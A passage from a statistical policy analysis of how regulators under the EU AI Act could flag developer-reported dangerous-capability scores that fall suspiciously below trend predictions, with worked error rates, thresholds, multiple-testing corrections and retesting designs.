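Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider has complied. Before making a formal request, it can begin a structured dialogue with the provider. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for serious, large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can request access to the model through its programming interface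 or other technical means, including source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines for breaching the main obligations, giving misleading answers or refusing access can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A flag has no legal force of its own, but it could give the Commission a specific question to ask. If a developer reported 35% on a hacking test against a prediction of 60%, the Commission could request the model version, token limits, individual task results and any evidence for the developer's explanation. If the answers didn't resolve the matter, the Commission could have experts rerun the test. A much higher score under the same rules would raise doubts about whether the developer had met its duty to evaluate the model with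 state-of-the-art methods, while a score near 35% would suggest the prediction was wrong.

The Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Commission a formal alert if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. A low score alone probably wouldn't meet that standard, because it may have an innocent cause, such as filtered training data. The panel would need other evidence that the model was more dangerous than its developer had reported.

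The Act doesn't provide for random evaluations. The Commission would have to justify each one as a response to insufficient information or as an investigation of systemic risk, so the simplest way to run them at random may be for developers to agree to retests in advance.

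## How often a flag would be wrong

The check's error rate depends mostly on scatter, the typical distance between a soundly tested score and its prediction. Scatter is in different units in the cases so far, so they need a common table before anyone can calculate the error rate. The error rates below are illustrations because several inputs are guesses.

### Scatter across the cases

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied 96 configurations of recent models (a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting), all of which the testing company Artificial Analysis had run on the same twelve benchmarks. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. On four tests of professional work and tool use, predictions from the average of the other scores typically missed by 0.47 of the standard deviation across models.

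In *The Price of Intelligence*, a separate study of AI prices, Zhu (2026) fitted one capability number per model to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The typical error was 0.45 on the log-odds scale.

| Case | Basis of the prediction | Typical miss | Tried on scores left out of the fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, twelve benchmarks | Average of the other scores | 0.47 of the spread | Yes |
| Zhu, twelve benchmarks | Release date and scale | 0.74 of the spread | Yes |
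| Epoch AI, correlation of 0.90 | ECI | 0.44 of the spread | No |
| Epoch AI, correlation of 0.73 | One other benchmark | 0.68 of the spread | No |
| Ho and colleagues | One capability number | 10 points | No |
| Pimpale and colleagues | First principal component | 6.8 points | Yes, on later models |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Training compute | 10.2 points | Yes, on later models |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Other known scores | 4.6 points (median) | Yes |
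| Virology example with ten models | ECI | 2.9 points | Yes, one model at a time |
| Zhu, price study | One capability number | 0.45 in log-odds | No |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute, within a developer and period | About 0.50 in log-odds | No |

Figures in the same unit are not always comparable. A share of the spread, like a correlation, depends on how much the models differ in ability. A miss in percentage points depends on where the scores lie. For example, a miss of 0.45 in log-odds is about 11 points when the predicted score is 50%, but only 4 points when it is 90%. Zhu's price study therefore agrees fairly well with Ho and colleagues' 10 points in the middle of the range. Predictions also look more accurate on the scores used to fit them than they would on new models. The table omits Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead because one striking model can't show the typical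 miss.

Zhu's typical miss of 0.47 is the best starting point for a check on agent tests, since the models are recent and the four tests involve practical work. But none of the tests measures a dangerous capability, and Artificial Analysis tested every model in the same way, whereas developers use different tools and budgets, which probably adds scatter. The miss also depends on the general measure used. It doubled to 0.95 when Zhu replaced the plain average with the first factor from a three-factor analysis, which is hardly better than predicting the same score for every model.

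### Error rates for a single test

By the formula used earlier for the ECI, if predicted and well-elicited scores have a correlation of r, the scatter around the predictions is √(1 − r²) times the spread between models.

Suppose an outsider flags every score that is more than two standard deviations below its prediction, measured by the spread of the prediction errors. If those errors are normally distributed, 2.3% of sound reports will be flagged by chance, however strongly dangerous capability scores correlate with general capability.

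Suppose weak testing lowers a score by one standard deviation of the models' scores, or about 17 percentage points in the first section's worked example. With r = 0.9, the scatter is √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.436 standard deviations, so the loss equals 1 / 0.436 ≈ 2.29 scatters. The average under-elicited score is then 0.29 scatters below the flagging threshold, and about 62% of such scores would be flagged.

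| Correlation | Scatter | Caught if weak testing costs one unit | Caught if it costs half a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 94% | 42% |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 62% | 20% |
| 0.88 | 0.47 | 54% | 17% |
| 0.73 | 0.68 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.67 | 0.74 | 26% | 9% |

The top row uses the correlation from the virology example, which is probably too optimistic because it comes from only ten models. The 0.88 row corresponds to Zhu's predictions from other scores, and the 0.67 row to Zhu's predictions from release date and scale. Zhu reduced the scatter from 0.47 to 0.43 by using several factors instead of one average, which would raise the share caught from 54% to about 62%. Using several factors improved predictions with simple linear methods but made them less accurate with methods based on decision trees.

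Weak elicitation could plausibly lower a score by one unit, but there is no good evidence that it typically does. In the first section's examples, better elicitation greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score but barely changed Claude Opus 5's. Only the amount by which the loss exceeds that in other developers' tests counts here, because a shared loss also lowers the predicted score.

### Right and wrong flags among 100 reports

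The share of flags that are right depends on how common under-elicitation is. Suppose developers publish 100 reports with one score each, and weak testing has lowered 10 of the scores by one unit. With r = 0.9, the check flags about 6 of the 10 under-elicited reports (10 × 0.62) and about 2 of the 90 sound ones (90 × 0.023). About three-quarters of the flags are therefore right, and the check misses about 4 under-elicited reports.

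| Under-elicited reports per 100 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 36% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 75% | 3.8 |
| 30 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 11.5 |

The same calculation shows that an unflagged score is only weak evidence of adequate testing. In the middle row, 4% of unflagged reports are under-elicited, compared with 10% of all reports. If weak testing lowers a score by only half a unit, 8% of unflagged reports are under-elicited, which is close to the rate for all reports.

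Low scores with honest causes add to the false alarms. Suppose 5 of the 90 soundly tested models in the middle row had hazardous material filtered out of their training data, which lowered their scores by one unit. The check would flag about 3 of them, raising the number of wrong flags from 2 to 5, and only 55% of all flags would be right. Developers could prevent most of these extra flags by disclosing their filtering in advance, if outsiders can confirm it.

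### Choosing the threshold

A threshold closer to the prediction catches more weak testing but raises more false alarms. The table shows this at r = 0.9 for the same 100 reports, 10 of which are under-elicited by one unit.

| Threshold, in scatters below the prediction | Right flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| 1.5 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

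The best choice depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. A score x scatters below its prediction is

e^(2.29x − 2.63)

times as likely to come from an under-elicited report as from a sound one. The odds before seeing the score are 1 to 9. If a wrong flag costs as much as a miss, the outsider should flag a report once this ratio exceeds 9, which happens at x ≈ 2.1. If a miss costs ten times as much, the ratio only has to exceed 0.9, and the threshold moves to 1.1 scatters.

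A threshold of two scatters is therefore sensible only if an unnecessary question is about as bad as a missed case of weak testing. Answering a private request for token limits and task results takes a developer perhaps a few days, so a threshold nearer to one scatter could be reasonable for such requests. A public accusation could do much more harm and would need evidence beyond the flag, whatever the threshold. Whoever runs the check could set one threshold for asking questions and a stricter one for demanding a retest, as long as they fix both before seeing the scores.

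### Several tests in one report

A developer may report ten dangerous capability scores for one model. If the misses are independent, the chance that a sound report has at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰ ≈ 21%.

About 19 of 90 sound reports would get a flag. If the misses on different tests have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a flag on a sound report falls to about 13%, still nearly six times the rate for one test.

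The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With ten tests, keeping the rate for a whole report at 2.3% requires a rate of 0.23% per test, or a threshold of about 2.8 scatters. This mainly makes it harder to catch a developer that tests only one ability badly. If bad testing lowers a score by one unit and r = 0.9, the chance of catching that one low score falls from 62% to 29%. If the developer tests all ten abilities badly and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one correct flag is still about 97%.

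The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of flags that are wrong rather than the chance of any wrong flag. The outsider calculates a p-value for each test, which is the chance that a sound score would fall at least as far below its prediction as the reported score did, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten tests and a limit of 5%, the outsider compares the smallest with 0.5%, the second with 1.0%, the third with 1.5%, and so on. The outsider then flags the test with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every test that comes before it in the order.

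Suppose four of the ten scores are 3.0, 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 scatters below their predictions, and the rest are close to theirs. The four p-values are 0.14%, 0.35%, 0.62% and 1.8%, all within their limits, so all four tests are flagged. A Bonferroni correction at 5% would flag only the first two. If the shortfall of 2.1 scatters were the only large one, neither method would flag it.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 32 statistical tests of what makes benchmark scores hard to predict. All 17 results that were significant before the correction stayed significant with the false discovery rate limited to 1%. The correction can remove very few significant results when many effects are real.

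### Too few reference models

The calculations so far assume that the outsider knows exactly where the trend line runs and how large the scatter is. With 15 reference models, both are estimates. If the new model's general index is two standard deviations above the reference models' average, the first section's formula gives a threshold of

2.21 × √(1 + 1/15 + 4/14) ≈ 2.6 scatters.

The multiplier is 2.21 instead of 2 because the scatter is uncertain. Leaving the threshold at 2 would raise the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to about 5%. Widening it to 2.6 keeps the rate at 2.3% but lowers the detection rate for one-unit losses from 62% to about 43% with r = 0.9, and from 30% to about 20% with r = 0.73.

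| Reference models | Threshold for a model of average ability | Threshold for a model two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

An experiment by Zeng and Papailiopoulos shows a similar pattern in real scores. They took 23 benchmarks with at least 30 known scores each, revealed some of the scores, and predicted ten hidden ones. The median width of an 80% prediction interval fell from 32 points with 5 revealed scores to 25 with 10 and 23 with 15. It barely narrowed between 15 and 20, because most of the remaining width came from scatter that more models can't remove. The experiment didn't require predicting scores for a model stronger than all the others. In that case, additional reference models near the frontier would probably help more.

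### Scatter that is not uniform

An outsider who assumes the same scatter in percentage points for every score will get uneven error rates. Suppose the true scatter is 0.45 in log-odds, as in Zhu's price study, but the outsider flags every score more than 14 percentage points below its prediction. The outsider would then flag a sound report about 10% of the time if its predicted score was 50%, but only 1% of the time if it was 90%. Measuring the shortfall in log-odds would correct this problem.

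Scatter probably also differs between tests. Zhu's price study assumes the same scatter for every benchmark, partly because many benchmarks had too few scores to estimate it separately. Dangerous capability tests often have too few scores as well, so an outsider may have to use a figure from ordinary benchmarks without knowing whether it fits.

Large misses are also more common than a bell curve implies. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 80% intervals averaged 19.6 points wide. On a bell curve, the matching 95% intervals would be about 30 points wide, but theirs averaged 35.4. An outsider who estimated the scatter from the 80% intervals and flagged reports at two scatters would flag nearly 4% of sound reports instead of 2.3%, assuming high and low misses are equally common.

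An outsider can partly tell in advance which predictions are reliable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second program to estimate each prediction's error from the amount of related data and the disagreement between prediction methods. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions with the smallest estimated errors, compared with 4.6 for all predictions. They also found that scores were easier to predict for reasoning models than for other models. An outsider could use this information to set a separate threshold for each report, or decline to judge reports whose predictions have too little support.

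### Related models and moving trends

Models from one developer may tend to fall on the same side of the trend line, which would cause false alarms to cluster. If the deviations of a developer's successive models have a correlation of 0.5, a properly tested model that follows a false alarm has about an 18% chance of being falsely flagged too, compared with the usual 2.3%. Two flags in a row would then be weaker evidence of bad testing than if the deviations were independent.

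The evidence for this effect is mixed. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted a model's scores without data from the same developer's other models, the error did not clearly increase. Developer-specific patterns may therefore be small on most benchmarks but matter on a few.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) handles related models by giving each family its own set of common abilities, estimated from members that have already been tested. To construct a prediction interval for a new member, it simulates many possible scores, allowing for uncertainty about the family's abilities and the fitted curves as well as ordinary scatter. The weakness for flagging is that if a developer always tests its models badly, the family would seem to have low ability in that field.

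A trend can also change after the outsider has fitted it. If scores start to level off and sound results lie half a scatter below the old line, the false-alarm rate rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. If sound results lie half a scatter above the old line, the rate falls to 0.6%, but the share of one-unit losses caught with r = 0.9 falls from 62% to 42%. Mathematics scores shifted upwards in this way in the study by Zhang, Jin and colleagues.

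Even an index that ranks models reliably can give poor predictions. In the price study, removing six benchmarks with signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998). But the removal changed the distances between models, which roughly halved the estimated effect of rising capability on prices under two of the methods. A prediction for a model beyond the reference set also depends on those distances.

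### Designs that could do better

Averaging the shortfalls on several related tests reduces the effect of chance. Suppose weak testing lowers all five of a developer's hacking scores by half a unit, with r = 0.9. A single test would catch this 20% of the time. The average of five would catch it 71% of the time if the prediction errors were independent, but only 30% if they had a correlation of 0.5. The false-alarm rate would be 2.3% in each case.

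Prediction errors on different hacking tests may well be related. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that most of 23 cybersecurity tasks separated stronger from weaker models along one dominant dimension, so adding tasks may provide little new information. Averaging can also hide a single lowered score. If a developer lowered one of the five scores by a full unit, checking the average would catch it at most about 17% of the time, compared with 62% for checking that test directly.

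An outsider could also pool results across models by adapting the regression that Zhang, Jin and colleagues used to look for leaked mathematics questions, adding a term for one developer's average shortfall. That estimate still wouldn't separate the effects of weak testing from those of filtering and specialisation.

The outsider would compare a developer's successive models and look for a sudden change in the shortfall, which removes the effect of any strength or weakness the models share. With r = 0.9, this comparison catches a new one-unit loss about 95% of the time if the models' prediction errors have a correlation of 0.8. It does no better than the ordinary check if the correlation is 0.5, and it catches only 35% of such losses if the errors are independent, because it includes chance variation from two scores. It would also miss a developer that has always tested badly, since that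 developer's shortfall doesn't change.

Ranking is the most practical design if independent testers can repeat some of the tests. They would rank all the reports by shortfall, measured in scatters, and retest the models with the largest shortfalls. If 10 of the same 100 reports were under-elicited by one unit, the ten largest shortfalls would include about 7 of those 10 with r = 0.9 and about 5 with r = 0.73. If the loss were only half a unit, the ten largest would include about 4 with r = 0.9 and 3 with r = 0.73. Ten reports chosen at random would include 1 on average.

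Ranking reports requires no flagging threshold, and the order stays the same if the trend has shifted equally for every model. Testers could still prioritize models close to a safeguard threshold, and would need to reserve some retests for randomly chosen reports.

### What nobody has measured

The most important unknown is how often reports are under-elicited. The example assumed 10 in 100, which could be far too high or too low, and the share of correct flags rose from 36% to 92% as the assumed rate rose from 2 to 30 in 100. Nobody appears to have measured how much weak testing typically lowers scores across developers either, or how often filtering and other honest causes lower them by the same amount.

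The correlations also come mostly from ordinary benchmarks. The check requires the correlation between general capability and well-elicited scores on each dangerous capability test, across models of similar strength. It also requires estimates of how strongly prediction errors are correlated across hacking or biology tests and across one developer's models. These correlations determine whether pooling tests and comparing successive models help.

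Counting flags can't show how many scores weak testing has lowered, or by how much. With r = 0.9, we would expect about 8 flags per 100 reports if weak testing had lowered 10 of the 100 scores by one unit, or if it had lowered 34 of them by half a unit. To tell these cases apart, testers would have to thoroughly retest a random sample of models and record how much each score rises.
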